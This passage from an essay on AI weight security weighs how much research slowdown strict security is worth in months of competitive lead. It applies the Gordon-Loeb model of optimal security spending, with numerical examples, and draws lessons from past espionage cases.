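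Slower research is the hardest cost of security to put in dollars, but it can be measured in months of lead over competitors. Suppose a company is 12 months ahead, a theft would wipe out the lead, and the chance of theft over two years is 50 percent. Its expected lead at the end of the two years is six months. If security slows its research by 10 percent, the company loses 2.4 months of progress over that period, so its lead without a theft is 9.6 months. The security therefore increases the expected lead only if it reduces the chance of theft below 37.5 percent.

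A 25 percent slowdown would reduce the lead to six months even without a theft, so the security would have to stop every theft to break even. Aschenbrenner compares 90 percent speed with nothing at all, which assumes that theft is certain without the security and impossible with it. Nobody has measured the slowdown. His conclusion still holds under milder assumptions if it is 10 percent, but the pessimists are right if it is much larger.

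### How much to spend

These thresholds show whether a given budget is better than nothing, but a smaller budget might be better still. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, offered the best-known way to find the right amount. Their model has three main quantities:

- *L* is the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that someone attempts one.
- *v* is the vulnerability, the chance that an attempt succeeds without extra security.
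- *S*(*z*) is the chance that it succeeds after the owner spends *z* on extra security.

The net benefit of spending *z* is (*v* − *S*(*z*)) × *L* − *z*. The owner should keep spending until another dollar reduces the expected loss by only one dollar. For two families of functions *S*, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best budget never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss *vL*.

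Mathematicians later extended the result to log-convex functions, according to *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), an overview of the model, and *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022). A function is log-convex if each further dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. If *x* is the share of the original risk left at the best budget, that budget cannot exceed *vL* × *x* ln(1/*x*). The maximum of *x* ln(1/*x*) is 1/*e*, so the ceiling is *vL*/*e*.

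In the hypothetical case where rivals have other routes, theft would cost $3 billion. Suppose the chance of theft is 50 percent and $1 billion of security lowers it to 10 percent. That reduces the expected loss by $1.2 billion, for a net gain of $0.2 billion. But if each dollar removes the same share of the remaining risk, spending about $0.55 billion lowers the chance of theft to 21 percent and gives a larger net gain of about $0.33 billion. That budget is about 37 percent of the $1.5 billion expected loss without the security.

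The ceiling does not hold if security works only when it is complete. Suppose the first half billion dollars pays for a building but leaves the network unfinished, so intruders can still get in. Spending the full $1 billion is then the best choice, even though it is 67 percent of the expected loss. SL5 is probably partly like this, because isolating the training computers achieves little if staff can still copy files onto a drive. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, also found smooth functions that satisfy the original conditions but justify spending up to half of the expected loss. When he relaxed one technical condition, the share could come close to 100 percent.

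Other assumptions of the model fit AI weights badly. Gordon and Loeb excluded national assets and catastrophic losses, for which an owner might reasonably pay extra to avoid the worst outcome. They held the chance of an attempt fixed, although a state may give up on a well-guarded company and go after its supplier. The 2022 model allows for an attacker who responds, but it assumes the attacker is rational and guided by economic considerations, which describes a criminal group better than a government afraid of losing a war.

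A company also bears only part of the loss from a theft. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes a version of the model that adds the harm to outsiders. In the basic model, a 50 percent chance of a $10 billion theft gives an expected loss of $5 billion and a spending ceiling of about $1.8 billion. If the company would bear only $2 billion of the loss, its own ceiling is about $0.37 billion. Ladish and Aschenbrenner therefore have a good economic argument for public money or binding rules, even if one doubts their estimates of the threat.

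Another of Gordon and Loeb's results supports Brundage. For one of their two families, the owner should spend nothing on extremely vulnerable secrets, because each dollar removes so little risk. Their example is a firm's plan to sell a business unit. So many people could leak the plan that even mild protection may cost too much. A simple AI technique known to hundreds of researchers may be similar, while a file that few people can access is a better candidate for heavy spending.

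### Which lessons carry over

The lessons about how thieves get in apply almost unchanged to AI weights. AI companies also have insiders, suppliers and neglected old systems, and they hire too quickly for vetting to catch everyone who would volunteer to spy.

The most reassuring lesson of the aircraft cases is that thieves need years to use what they steal. This still applies to stolen training methods and chip designs, but not to weights. Detecting the theft of a model a month later does not recover it, so monitoring is most valuable while the transfer is still in progress.

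As in the Soviet bloc, a steady supply of stolen secrets is probably worth more to the thief than a single theft. A company that loses one model and then stops the leak loses much less than one whose intruder stays for five releases.

The evidence that secrecy slows research suggests that strict security could slow AI research too, but it doesn't show by how much. Before committing billions of dollars, a company could collect some of the missing evidence by putting one research group under strict security rules for a few months and comparing its progress with that of similar groups.
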